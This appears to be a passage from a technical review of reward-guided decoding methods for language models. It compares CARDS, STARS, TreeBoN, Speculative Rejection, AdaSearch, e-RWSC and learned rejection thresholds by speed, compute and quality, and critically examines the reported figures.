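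Once trained, the scorer can guide each token choice by multiplying the token's probability by exp(λV), where λ plays the role of 1/β. The software can also sample K blocks of M tokens, keep the block with the highest value, and repeat. Mudgal and colleagues report that this blockwise version matched the reward of Best-of-K with up to ten times fewer candidates. Their main experiments used the smallest version of PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023.

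Even with a perfect scorer of this kind, token-level sampling wouldn't match the target distribution. Mudgal and colleagues prove that exp(λV) is optimal for an objective that considers one token at a time and assumes the base model will finish the response unaided. They note that this objective is more restrictive than the whole-response objective that leads to S.

A scorer could learn S by predicting exp(r/β) and converting the result. But at β = 0.7, the targets for the risky prefix would be 1 and about 1.6 million, so a few high-reward responses would dominate training. Each new value of β would also need a new scorer. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Rashid and colleagues discuss, instead learns a series of functions that approximate the prefix probabilities under the target distribution.

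The main drawback of a prefix scorer is that it depends on the base model. V is the average reward of one model's completions, and Rashid and colleagues object that every new base model needs new responses and a newly trained scorer. Mudgal and colleagues, however, report that the benefits carried over to a base model the scorer hadn't seen, without retraining. In Rashid and colleagues' tests, CD-FUDGE scored lower than ARGS on all three tasks, so learning the value function doesn't guarantee better steering than an ordinary reward model. But these results come from a competing team, and the gap was clear only on summaries.

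### Process reward models

Process reward models avoid the mismatch because they are trained to judge intermediate steps, but they need text that divides into recognisable steps. For mathematics, Quamar and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from the Qwen family. Their software looked for markers such as "Step 1", inserted a special token after each step and averaged the model's scores at those tokens. Blocks of 32 tokens often cut a step short, so the team used blocks of 64. Some base models wrote no explicit markers, which left the process reward model with less to score.

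Process reward models score individual reasoning steps, but a general answer about leasing a car has no such steps, and a correct step is not necessarily helpful. Li and colleagues note that these models are typically not designed for alignment tasks. They also considered reward models that score every token, but described them as expensive and unstable to train.

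## How much time does segment-level sampling save?

In tests by Li and colleagues, CARDS took 68% to 80% less time than Best-of-20. Part of that saving comes from the choice of 20 drafts, and part comes from the software apparently generating them one after another. CARDS saves less time compared with methods that also drop weak text early, and it could lose much of its advantage when a server handles many requests at once.

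### Running times on HH-RLHF

Li and colleagues timed the methods on HH-RLHF prompts, with responses of up to 128 tokens and two base models from 2023. One of the methods, TreeBoN, is a version of Best-of-N that continues only the most promising partial drafts. The table gives minutes per 100 responses:

| Method | LLaMA 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 234.7 | 236.7 |
| Token-level guidance, 40 candidates | 238.7 | 244.3 |
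| Whole-response rejection sampling | 224.3 | 176.4 |
| TreeBoN | 96.2 | 63.4 |
| CARDS | 75.8 | 48.4 |

CARDS took 66% less time than whole-response rejection sampling on LLaMA and 73% less on Mistral. It took only 21% less time than TreeBoN on LLaMA and 24% less on Mistral.

The 2024 version of the paper claims that CARDS is five times as fast as token-level guidance and makes a ninth as many calls. Both figures are for Mistral. On LLaMA, CARDS was 3.1 times as fast and made a sixth as many calls.

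CARDS's lead over TreeBoN is less certain than its lead over the other methods. Two CARDS runs on LLaMA with the same listed settings took 75.8 and 66.1 minutes, a difference about half as large as the gap between CARDS and TreeBoN. But CARDS was faster than TreeBoN on both base models, so its lead is less likely to be due to chance.

CARDS is still much slower than generating text without steering. At about 52 milliseconds per call, an unsteered 128-token response takes about 7 seconds. CARDS took 45 seconds on LLaMA and 29 on Mistral.

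### Do call counts predict running time?

In CARDS, running time is usually roughly proportional to the number of calls. Li and colleagues timed the 45 combinations of β and target reward that they tried on LLaMA. Time divided by the number of calls is 49 to 55 milliseconds in 41 of them. It is 61 to 66 milliseconds in the other four, perhaps because of other work on the same machine. For example, two runs with 689 calls per response took 58 and 76 minutes.

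The number of reward calls is a poor guide to how much time different methods take. On LLaMA, token-level guidance took 27 milliseconds per call, about half as long as CARDS. Token-level guidance has all 40 candidates for a position available at once, so the GPU can score them together, whereas CARDS has to make its calls one after another.

The size of the reward model also affects decoding time. In a test of weak-to-strong alignment, which steers a larger model with a smaller one, Li and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one of 3 billion parameters. Token-level guidance still made 5,248 calls per response, but its time fell from 239 to 134 minutes per 100 responses. CARDS took 47 minutes, making it 2.8 times as fast as token-level guidance.

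The smaller reward model gave worse results, however. GPT-4 rated CARDS 5.48 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.28 with the larger reward model and 5.26 without steering. Claude 3 rated it 6.26, below the 6.49 it gave the unsteered model. Token-level guidance did far worse, with 3.49 from GPT-4 and 4.72 from Claude 3. Li and colleagues observed elsewhere that token-level guidance gets faster but produces worse text when the language model and reward model divide text into tokens differently. If they did so here, that could explain some of the drop in both time and quality.

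They also compared the two methods on BeaverTails and HelpSteer, two other collections of prompts, with LLaMA as the base model:

| Prompts | Method | Calls per response | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Token-level guidance | 5,248 | 126 |
| BeaverTails | CARDS | 895 | 53 |
| HelpSteer | Token-level guidance | 5,248 | 818 |
| HelpSteer | CARDS | 1,121 | 281 |

Token-level guidance had the same call count on HelpSteer and BeaverTails but took 6.5 times as long on HelpSteer. Some of this difference may come from a larger test, since the paper doesn't give the number of responses in each. But that would slow both methods by the same factor, and CARDS's time per call rose only 4.2-fold. Longer prompts could account for the rest. Unless the software caches the prompt, the reward model has to process it again for every candidate, and token-level guidance has far more candidates.

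CARDS had a larger speedup over token-level guidance on HelpSteer than on BeaverTails, even though it reduced calls by less. It was 2.9 times as fast with 4.7 times fewer calls on HelpSteer, compared with 2.4 times as fast with 5.9 times fewer calls on BeaverTails.

The prompts also affect how many candidates CARDS rejects. Compared with HH-RLHF, it made 28% more calls for HelpSteer on LLaMA and 26% more for UltraFeedback on Mistral. An operator can fix the number of drafts in Best-of-N in advance, but the compute CARDS needs depends on how hard it is to reach the target reward for each prompt.

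### Could the baselines have run faster?

Best-of-20 took 141 seconds per response on LLaMA, or 55 milliseconds for each of its 2,580 calls. CARDS, which has to make its calls one at a time, took almost the same time per call. The 20 drafts therefore seem to have been generated one after another, although the paper describes them as generated in parallel.

Generating the twenty drafts as a batch would take 129 rounds, or about 7 seconds if a round took as long as a single call. Even if batching doubled the time per round, a response would take about 14 seconds, compared with 45 seconds for CARDS. The batch should have fit in memory. Li and colleagues list Nvidia RTX A6000 and L40S GPUs, which each have 48 gigabytes. At 16-bit precision, the base model and the reward model take up about 28 gigabytes, and the cache for twenty drafts of 300 tokens each, including the prompt, would need about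 3 more.

For one user on an otherwise idle GPU, Best-of-20 would then be at least three times as fast as CARDS on LLaMA. CARDS would still generate fewer tokens, 833 instead of 2,560, and this difference matters more on a busy server.

CARDS's saving depends on whether the reward model caches text it has already read. Suppose its 39 reward calls each cover an average of 70 response tokens. Without caching, the reward model reads about 2,700 tokens, and the two models together process about 3,600. That is about 30% less than the 5,120 for Best-of-20, before counting the prompt. The reward model also reads the prompt 39 times for CARDS and 20 times for Best-of-20, so a prompt of about 80 tokens would eliminate the saving, assuming the base model reads the prompt once in each case. Caching in the reward model would cut CARDS's total to about 1,700 response tokens and keep most of its advantage.

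The software may also have stopped whole-response rejection sampling after 20 drafts on LLaMA, where the average was 19.95 drafts per response, but the paper mentions no such limit. If there was one, almost every response must have reached it, because even a 1% chance of each draft passing would have lowered the average to 18.2.

But with the settings for CARDS, a draft with the unsteered model's average reward of 5.80 has a 2% chance of passing. At that chance, with a limit of 20 drafts, the average would be about 16.5. Without a limit, a 5% chance of passing would also lead to an average of 20, so the figure may be a coincidence. If the software did stop after 20 drafts, the full method would take longer than 224 minutes, and CARDS's true saving is greater than 66%.

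### A later comparison with fewer drafts

*Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, August 2025), from the same group at Purdue, used CARDS as a baseline for a new method that needs no separate reward model during generation. The comparison also included Best-of-N, with five or ten drafts instead of 20. The experiments used Llama 3 8B and two models from OPT, an older family from Meta. The reward models that steered them had roughly 0.1 to 0.5 billion parameters. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the finished responses, and the paper calls its score the gold reward.

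| Base model | Method | Gold reward | Base-model calls | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No steering | 5.63 | 128 | 6.5 |
| | Best-of-10 | 6.37 | 1,280 | 58.0 |
| | TreeBoN | 6.44 | 841 | 48.1 |
| | CARDS | 6.41 | 791 | 45.7 |
| OPT 6.7B | No steering | 3.21 | 128 | 5.5 |
| | Best-of-5 | 3.28 | 640 | 22.7 |
| | TreeBoN | 3.27 | 802 | 25.6 |
| | CARDS | 2.93 | 414 | 12.9 |
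| OPT 13B | No steering | 3.13 | 128 | 9.5 |
| | Best-of-5 | 3.49 | 640 | 69.4 |
| | TreeBoN | 3.61 | 969 | 69.4 |
| | CARDS | 3.35 | 742 | 50.1 |

CARDS was only 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as Best-of-N here. Much of the change comes from the number of drafts. With 20 drafts, Best-of-N would take about 116 seconds on Llama 3, and CARDS would be 2.5 times as fast. But Best-of-N needed only ten drafts to match CARDS's gold reward almost exactly, so 1.3 is the fairer figure for that model. CARDS's lead over TreeBoN on Llama 3 was only 5%.

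On OPT 6.7B, CARDS was faster than Best-of-5 but had a lower gold reward than the unsteered model (2.93 against 3.21). The difference may be noise, since these are single runs. Two runs with the same settings differed by 0.41 points in the original CARDS experiments, which used the same LLaMA reward model for the gold reward. But CARDS took 2.3 times as long as the unsteered model with no sign of a benefit. The small reward model may partly explain this, because Best-of-5 improved the gold reward by only 0.07.

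The Best-of-5 time on OPT 13B looks too high. Generating five drafts took 7.3 times as long as generating one unsteered response, and it took exactly as long as TreeBoN even though Best-of-5 made a third fewer base-model calls. At the unsteered model's speed of 74 milliseconds per call, Best-of-5 would take about 47 seconds, slightly less than CARDS.

Best-of-N again appears to have generated its drafts one at a time, since ten drafts on Llama 3 took nearly nine times as long as one unsteered response. Generating them as a batch would probably make Best-of-10 faster than CARDS for a single request.

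### Handling several requests at once

A server normally generates text for many users in the same batch. This is harder with CARDS, because segments end at different times and some need to be generated again. If the software calls the reward model only when every segment is ready, the segments that finish early have to wait.

Li and colleagues avoid the wait by ending all the segments in a batch together, when their average entropy reaches the threshold. They also group prompts of similar length, so that short prompts need less padding. Their test on Mistral gave these results:

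| Batch size | Average reward | Base-model calls | Reward calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.17 | 568 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 10.78 | 583 | 15.1 |
| 4 | 9.74 | 927 | 15.3 |

The average reward fell by 2.43 points between the smallest and largest batch, though it stayed above the target of 9.0. GPT-4's rating fell from 7.66 to 7.48, and Claude 3's fell from 8.12 to 7.92, close to its rating of 7.89 for the unsteered model.

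The shared boundaries are a likely cause. Suppose one text in a batch of four has an entropy of 4.0 and the other three have 0.5. The average is about 1.4, below the Mistral threshold of 2.0, so the segment continues past a point where the first text should have stopped. If instead three texts have an entropy of 2.5 and the fourth has 0.7, the average is 2.05, so the segment ends and the fourth text stops in the middle of a phrase.

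The paper gives no running times for this test, and the call counts are hard to interpret. Dividing base-model calls by reward calls gives 39 tokens per candidate at batch size 2 and 60 at batch size 4, but CARDS is supposed to end a segment after about 32 tokens. The difference would make sense if each base-model call covers the whole batch, while the reward calls are averages per response.

On that reading, a batch of four takes 927 base-model calls and about 61 reward calls, or 247 calls per finished response, compared with 597 for a response generated alone. Batching four requests would then produce at most 2.4 times as many responses per minute.

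Li and colleagues suggest iteration-level batching, also called continuous batching, as a better solution. With this technique, a finished response leaves the batch immediately and another request can take its place. They leave it for future work and warn that it may make memory use less stable.

### STARS: segments of equal length

STARS keeps CARDS's probabilistic test and rising threshold, but the reward model scores each text after every K tokens. This simplifies batching because all the segments in a batch have the same length and finish together. In the first version of the paper, from 2025, Quamar and colleagues also argue that uncertainty-based segmentation adds computation. The entropy calculation adds almost none, so a better argument for fixed lengths is that they avoid the wait for the longest segment in a batch.

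The first version compares STARS with Best-of-N on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with about ten drafts for Best-of-N so that both methods have the same compute budget. The judge, a GPT-4 model, chose between each method's response and one from the same model without steering. These are the average win rates over the six models:

| Prompts | STARS | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 68.7% | 69.0% |
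| HarmfulQA (harmful requests) | 68.6% | 68.5% |
| IMDB (positive film reviews) | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| HH-RLHF red-teaming (adversarial requests) | 91.8% | 92.5% |

Checking segments instead of whole responses made no measurable difference to quality at this budget. On the first three sets of prompts, STARS was ahead in 10 of the 18 comparisons, and the two methods never differed by more than 3.2 percentage points. With 300 prompts, a win rate of about 70% has a standard error of 2.6 points.

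Quamar and colleagues also report that STARS beat supervised fine-tuning on IMDB by 8.7 to 14.9 points, and DPO on HH-RLHF by 3.3 points with one model and 4.3 with another. However, a fine-tuned model needs only ordinary generation for each response, while STARS needs several candidates.

The STARS paper highlights a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that won 61.6% of comparisons with a 405-billion-parameter Llama model when steered by STARS, up from 49.3% without it. But STARS lowered the win rate of a Qwen model from 50.7% to 41.6%, and that of a fine-tuned Llama model from 65.8% to 52.8%. Across the six small models, the win rate rose for two, fell for three and stayed the same for one.

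A later version of the paper compares STARS with CARDS directly and objects to uncertainty-based segmentation for two reasons. The first is that confident errors don't raise the entropy, so they don't trigger scoring in CARDS. The second is that long segments, called stragglers, hold up the rest of the batch.

CARDS's cap on segment length weakens both objections. With a cap of 32 tokens, a confident error can continue for at most 32 tokens before the reward model scores it, the same limit as with fixed 32-token segments. The cap also limits how long the other texts in a batch wait for the one with the longest segment.

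Quamar and colleagues measured the effect of stragglers on an A6000 GPU, using batches of 64 responses of up to 256 new tokens each. STARS reached 185 tokens per second, 54% more than CARDS at 120.5. If these figures count only tokens in the final responses, a full batch takes 89 seconds with STARS and 136 with CARDS.

This version of CARDS probably didn't use the 32-token cap. The paper gives an average segment length of 18.4 tokens and an average waste of 45.2. If "waste" means the tokens lost in a rejection, a 32-token segment can't lose 45. If it means the time a text spends waiting for the longest segment in its batch, measured in tokens, that segment would have about 18.4 + 45.2 = 63.6 tokens, which would fit a cap of 64.

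With a 32-token cap, a text whose segment is of average length would wait for at most about 14 tokens while the longest segment finished. It would still be idle for up to 42% of the generation time, so segments of equal length could help even if CARDS used its usual cap.

The win rates in the later version are also inconsistent. In the main comparison, CARDS does better than STARS, with 64.5% and 69.8% against 60.2% and 64.5%. The table labels these win-tie rates, although the judge's instructions didn't allow ties. In the batch test that produced the speed figures, where STARS was faster, the two methods' win rates are only 51.2% and 51.5%. If the opponent was again the unsteered model, neither method clearly improved the responses in that test.

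The software also increases the time lost to unequal segments. Quamar and colleagues used Hugging Face Transformers, a general-purpose library, and made the whole batch wait before each reward call. With continuous batching, which they didn't try, a server could score the segments that are ready while the base model continues with the others. This would reduce the time CARDS spends waiting for longer segments without forcing every text to stop at the same token.

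## Can fewer or shorter candidates do the same work?

Best-of-N generates every draft to the end, including those that look poor after a sentence or two. Several methods also use a large pool of drafts but use less compute on the weak ones. They can match or beat Best-of-N with far fewer tokens. However, most of them depend on scores for unfinished text, and one fills a whole GPU with drafts for a single request.

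### Speculative Rejection

Best-of-N leaves much of a GPU's memory empty at the start. Each draft's cache grows as the draft gets longer, so the software has to limit N to the number of drafts that will fit when they are complete. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, fill the empty space with extra drafts:

1. The base model starts a very large batch, for example 5,000 drafts, which would not fit in memory at full length.
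2. When memory is about to run out, the reward model scores every unfinished draft.
3. The software drops a fixed fraction of the drafts, starting with the lowest scores.
4. The base model continues the others until memory runs short again, and the software makes another cut.
5. When no drafts are left to continue, the software returns the completed one with the highest reward.

Suppose a GPU can hold 120 drafts of 2,048 tokens, and the software starts with 3,840 drafts and drops half at each cut:

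| Drafts in progress | Length when memory is full | New tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| 3,840 | 64 | 245,760 |
| 1,920 | 128 | 122,880 |
| 960 | 256 | 122,880 |
| 480 | 512 | 122,880 |
| 240 | 1,024 | 122,880 |
| 120 | 2,048 | 122,880 |

The total is about 860,000 tokens, compared with 7.9 million for Best-of-3,840. Reward calls rise from 3,840 to 7,560, but most of them cover short texts. Even without caching, the reward model processes only 1.5 million tokens instead of 7.9 million.

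Best-of-N would need 32 of these GPUs to generate all 3,840 drafts at once. Speculative Rejection needs one, although it generates only 9.1 times fewer tokens. The remaining factor of 3.5 comes from generating more tokens per step on the GPU. That part of the saving depends on large batches not slowing the GPU down much, and it shrinks on a busy server.

Short responses also reduce the benefit. The same GPU could hold 1,920 complete drafts of 128 tokens, so a batch of 3,840 would need only one cut before the end. Sun and colleagues saw a smaller improvement with Llama 3 8B Instruct than with models without instruction training, because its responses were shorter and led to fewer cuts.

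They illustrate the potential saving with 1,000 responses to a question about hacking into someone's bank account. The response with the highest final reward scored 2.92 after 256 tokens. Another scored −1.88 at that point and −0.50 at the end. Stopping every response that scored below 2.92 at 256 tokens would have kept the best one and, by their estimate, saved 85.5% of the tokens. This cutoff can't be known in advance, so the software drops a fixed fraction of responses instead.

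The estimate looks high. Any response that reaches the check has already used 256 tokens, so saving 85.5% would require those responses to average at least 1,766 tokens, which is very long for an answer to this question. If 85.5% is instead the share of responses that stop early, and a full response has 500 tokens, the saving would be about 42%.

The method also needs partial rewards to predict final ones among drafts for the same prompt. Sun and colleagues measured this correlation within each of 100 prompts and found it generally positive. These per-prompt correlations are better evidence than a correlation across prompts.

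In the main Speculative Rejection experiment, which used Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the method reached a reward on one H100 GPU that Best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to match. One GPU held 120 complete drafts, so Best-of-N needed between 1,920 and 3,840 drafts. The number of GPUs needed to match Speculative Rejection varied with the choice of models.

Some of Speculative Rejection's advantage may come from the software. Sun and colleagues wrote their own inference system for it but ran Best-of-N with the standard function in Hugging Face Transformers. A related test scored drafts by the average probability that the base model gave them. With Mistral 7B, Speculative Rejection took less than half as long as Best-of-120 on one GPU, even though it is designed to start with many more drafts. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this difference to an inefficiency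 in how the library ran Mistral. With Llama 3 8B, the two methods took about the same time.

GPT-4 Turbo also compared both methods' responses with those of Best-of-120. Speculative Rejection's length-adjusted win rate averaged 70.0% over three models, compared with 63.0% for Best-of-3,840. Most of this lead comes from Llama 3 8B, where the win rates were 77.9% and 57.9%. On Mistral 7B, Speculative Rejection had the lower win rate, at 73.3% compared with 77.2%.

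The 20-point lead on Llama 3 8B is hard to explain by better selection. Both methods use the same reward model, and stopping drafts early can discard good candidates from a given pool but can't add any. Differences in the starting batch or the generation software may have contributed. The experiments used 100 prompts and have no error bars. With that many prompts, a 70% win rate has a standard error of about 5 points.

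Dropping fewer drafts at each cut raises the final reward but takes longer. Sun and colleagues suggest adapting the fraction dropped to each prompt, since early scores are probably more reliable for some prompts than for others.

### TreeBoN

Unlike Speculative Rejection, TreeBoN, which Qiu, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the drafts it drops with new continuations of the ones it keeps. The base model writes several opening segments, the software keeps the best ones, and the base model then writes several continuations of each. This repeats until the responses are complete. Because many of the final candidates share an opening, they are less varied than independent drafts.

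To score the branches, TreeBoN compares the token probabilities of a DPO-trained model with those of the model before that training. The basic form of the score is

$$s(x, y_{\leq t}) = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

and TreeBoN gives the terms different weights. A token raises the score if DPO training made it more likely. For example, if training raised one token's probability from 30% to 60% and left the others unchanged, the sum is log 2, or 0.69.

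The unweighted score would judge unfinished text exactly if DPO training reached the target distribution. The ratio of the two models' probabilities for a prefix would then equal the average of exp(r/β) over its completions, divided by Z(x). The score would therefore equal the exact prefix score S minus β log Z(x), a term that is the same for every candidate. But an operator with such a model could sample from it directly. TreeBoN is useful when the DPO-trained model can rank branches well but can't write a good enough answer alone.

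Like other segment-by-segment methods, TreeBoN saves tokens only if it needs fewer candidates than Best-of-N. In Li and colleagues' tests, it was faster than Best-of-20 but slower than CARDS.

### AdaSearch and AdaBeam

AdaSearch, by Quamar and colleagues, keeps the best candidate for each block and generates more candidates for early blocks. In the main version, the base model writes 64 candidates for the first 32-token block, then 32, 16 and 8 for the next three. These 120 candidates contain 3,840 tokens in total, the same as Best-of-30.

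On HH-RLHF, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, Llama 3.1 8B responses generated with AdaSearch beat the same model's unsteered responses in 78.0% of comparisons. Responses generated with Best-of-30 did so in 68.7%. These figures don't show how often AdaSearch would beat Best-of-30 directly.

A uniform schedule, with 30 candidates for every block, already won 76.0%. The table averages the win rates over all eight models. "More early" combines three schedules that favour the first blocks, and "more late" combines their reverses:

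| Prompts | Best-of-30 | More late | Uniform | More early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70.5% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
| HarmfulQA | 79.1% | 83.3% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| IMDB | 80.8% | 80.2% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.1% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.4% |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from selecting block by block, which adds 4 to 8 points over Best-of-30. Favouring the early blocks adds another 1 to 2 points.

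STARS, from the same team, did no better than Best-of-N, perhaps because it had a smaller budget and accepts the first segment that passes its test instead of comparing all the candidates.

On GSM8K with Pythia 6.9B, an older model, AdaSearch had a win rate of 19.1% against the unsteered answer, compared with 21.7% for Best-of-30, a difference of about one standard error. More importantly, both rates are far below 50%, so the judge usually preferred the unsteered answer. AdaSearch also stayed below 50% with Llama 2 7B (39.9%) and DeepSeek 7B (42.1%). Quamar and colleagues suspect that the reward model can't score long chains of reasoning accurately.

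The budget also leaves out reward calls. AdaSearch makes 120 per response, compared with 30 for Best-of-30. This hardly matters for most of the tasks, because their reward models have 0.3 billion parameters or fewer. But on GSM8K, the process reward model has 7 billion parameters, and the blocks have 64 tokens. Without caching, the reward model processes 13,312 response tokens for AdaSearch and 7,680 for Best-of-30. The base model generates 7,680 tokens in either case, so AdaSearch takes about 37% more computation if the base model and reward model are the same size.

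AdaBeam applies the same schedules to a search that keeps several prefixes at once. The base model extends each prefix with several candidate blocks, and AdaBeam keeps the best results. On HH-RLHF, favouring the early blocks raised the win rate over a uniform search by 1.7 to 5.4 points on four models. Quamar and colleagues call the uniform search Tree-BoN, but it uses reward-model scores instead of the original method's DPO-based scores.

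### Stopping when the answer is clear

A fixed number of responses is wasteful on an easy prompt and may be too small for a hard one. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Chowdhury, 2026) proposes a stopping rule, e-RWSC, for questions with a definite final answer, such as a number. The base model writes complete responses one at a time, and the software groups them by answer. Sampling stops when there is strong evidence that the model would give one answer more than half the time.

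The evidence comes from a betting calculation. Each answer starts with a capital of 1 when it first appears. Before each new response, the software bets part of that capital on the response giving the same answer. If X is 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, the new capital is

$$E_{\text{new}} = E_{\text{old}}\,\big(1 + \lambda\,(X - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

where λ sets the size of the bet. If the answer appears in at most half of the model's responses, the factor in brackets averages at most 1, so the capital has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the capital has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The limit covers the whole run, so the software can check the capital after every response without raising the error rate.

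The software divides the permitted error rate among the different answers. The first answer to appear gets half, the second gets a sixth, and the j-th gets 1/(j(j+1)), so the shares add up to at most one. If the total error rate is 10%, the first answer gets 5% and its capital must reach 1/0.05 = 20. The largest bet in the experiments multiplies the capital by 1.8 after a match and by 0.2 otherwise. Six matches in a row after the first appearance give 1.8⁶ = 34, so the software can stop after seven responses at the earliest.

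The number of responses needed depends strongly on how often the model gives the same answer. By the paper's theory, an answer that appears 90% of the time needs about 8 responses to reach a capital of 20, and one that appears 60% of the time needs about 150. The reward model influences the size of the bets and picks the best-written response among those with the winning answer. A poor reward model can slow the process but doesn't affect the guarantee.

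Singh and Chowdhury tested several rules on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each cell gives the accuracy and the average number of responses:

| Method | At most 24 responses | At most 512 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 71.0% / 24 | 69.8% / 512 |
| Reward-weighted vote, no early stopping | 74.2% / 24 | 77.8% / 512 |
| ConSol | 75.4% / 8.0 | 74.8% / 12.3 |
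| SPRT-RWSC | 74.6% / 13.2 | 76.4% / 18.1 |
| e-RWSC | 74.4% / 15.6 | 78.0% / 196.1 |

With the higher limit, e-RWSC beats Best-of-512 by 8.2 percentage points and uses 62% fewer responses. But nearly all the gain in accuracy comes from voting on answers, since the same vote without early stopping reaches 77.8%. Best-of-N gets slightly worse with more responses, probably because of errors in the reward model.

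Simpler rules need far fewer responses. At the lower limit, ConSol, an earlier method that compares only the two leading answers, is slightly more accurate than e-RWSC and uses half as many responses. At the higher limit, SPRT-RWSC, a version of the new method without the guarantee, comes within 1.6 points of e-RWSC's accuracy with less than a tenth of the responses.

e-RWSC uses most of its responses on hard problems. At the higher limit of 512 responses per problem, it stopped early on 65% of the problems, after an average of 27.5 responses, and 94.5% of those answers were correct. The other 35% ran to the limit and used about 91% of all the responses. The guarantee covers only which answer the model gives most often, so e-RWSC stops just as quickly when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

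The rule doesn't transfer to open-ended requests. Two good answers to "Should you lease or buy a car?" rarely have identical content, so no answer would gain a majority. Rules based only on rewards could handle such prompts but did worse on MATH500. Singh and Chowdhury report that two of them, AdaBoN and BEACON, used 18.8 and 22.6 of the 24 permitted responses, with about the same accuracy as Best-of-24. A third, Pandora, stopped after four responses with one reward model and after an average of 14.9 with another. Like the target reward in CARDS, its stopping point depends on the reward model's scale.

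Generating responses one after another is also slow. Each response of about 500 tokens took 7.1 seconds to generate and 0.06 seconds to score, so an average run of 196 responses would take about 23 minutes. Generating responses in small batches would shorten the wait but would generate a few unnecessary responses.

### Rejecting less often with learned thresholds

Step-by-step rejection sampling is exact if its threshold is a ceiling that no candidate can exceed, but then almost every candidate fails. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, replace the ceiling with a threshold that a model learns to predict from the current partial output. For a partial output y and a candidate extension y′, the chance of passing is

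$$P(\text{accept}) = \min\big(1,\; \exp(\hat v(y') - B(y))\big)$$

Here $\hat v$ is an estimate of the exact prefix score divided by β, and B is the learned threshold, called the baseline. CARDS uses the same kind of test, but its threshold depends only on the prompt's score and the length of the response. A learned baseline can be low where the base model's continuations are all weak and high where some are strong.

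An operator chooses δ, the largest acceptable share of candidates above the baseline. The test treats those candidates alike, which causes the error in the output. The baseline has the form B(y) = b(y) + τ, where b is a learned prediction and τ is a safety margin. The margin comes from the Chernoff bound, which holds for any positive λ:

$$P(\hat v - b \geq \tau) \;\leq\; e^{-\lambda\tau}\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(\hat v - b)}\big]$$

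Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for τ gives

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(\hat v - b)}\big]\right)$$

Suppose the prediction errors $\hat v - b$ are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. With δ = 0.5, the smallest possible margin is 0.59, so a candidate whose value matches the prediction has a 55% chance of passing. With a fixed ceiling 5 points above that value, the chance would be 0.7%.

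Madhow and colleagues tested the method on LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model. The prompt asked for a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C, and each correct letter earned a third of a point. With strong steering, the results were:

| Method | Average reward | Base-model computation |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.766 | 1.00× |
| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 2.00× |
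| Learned baseline | 0.917 | 1.59× |
| Exact step-by-step rejection | 0.923 | 12.60× |

The learned baseline came close to exact rejection with an eighth of the base-model computation. Its lead over Best-of-2 is less certain, because each average has a margin of error of 0.017. The computation figures exclude training and running the value estimator. In another test, with a general reward model and 102 new prompts built from one template, the method again achieved higher reward than Best-of-N for the same base-model computation.

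The theory also covers models that write one token at a time, but the experiments don't test any. CARDS uses a single target reward for all prompts. A learned baseline could replace it, but the operator would then have to train a value estimator for the base model, which CARDS avoids.

### Memory, waiting time and weak openings

CARDS needs the least memory of these approaches because it works on one response at a time, but the user waits for each rejected segment. For a 128-token response, the difference looks like this:

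| Method | Most response tokens in memory | Rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| CARDS on LLaMA 7B | 128 | 872 |
| AdaSearch, starting with 64 candidates | 2,048 | 132 |
| Best-of-30 | 3,840 | 129 |
| Speculative Rejection, starting with 3,840 drafts | 245,760 | 130 |

The number of rounds for CARDS is the average number of calls that Li and colleagues measured. The other figures are calculations that assume AdaSearch stores the shared prefix once and Speculative Rejection runs on the GPU from the earlier example. A round takes longer with thousands of drafts than with one, so the last row understates the wait.

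The methods also differ in how they treat a response that starts badly and ends well. When the pool is large, Speculative Rejection is fairly unlikely to drop the best response. Suppose partial and final rewards for a prompt follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. If the method drops the half with the lower partial rewards, the response that would have been the best of 1,000 survives about 97% of the time, and the best of 20 about 85%, because a response with an exceptional final reward usually has an above-average partial reward. Even if the best response is dropped, other good ones are likely to remain.

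CARDS gives a low-scoring opening a small chance of passing, but it has no other drafts to fall back on if the one it accepts turns out badly. AdaSearch is stricter and keeps only the highest-scoring of 64 openings. Quamar and colleagues acknowledge that a plot twist in a story or the return statement at the end of a program may matter more than the opening. Best-of-N and e-RWSC avoid the risk of judging a response by its opening because they score only complete responses.

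## Can the reward calls be made cheaper or removed?

Decoding takes many reward calls because an ordinary reward model scores one text at a time, and it often processes each text from the beginning. Some newer reward models score every possible next token in one pass. Caching avoids processing the same prefix twice, and reward-shifted speculative sampling replaces the reward model with a small language model trained on preferences.

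### Scoring every next token at once

Rashid and colleagues introduced FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment) in February 2025. It has the same architecture as a language model, which outputs one number for every token in its vocabulary, but it is trained to output rewards. At each step, it takes the prefix and returns a score V for every possible next token. The software adds a multiple of V to the base model's log-probabilities and samples a token from the top candidates, much as RAD does.

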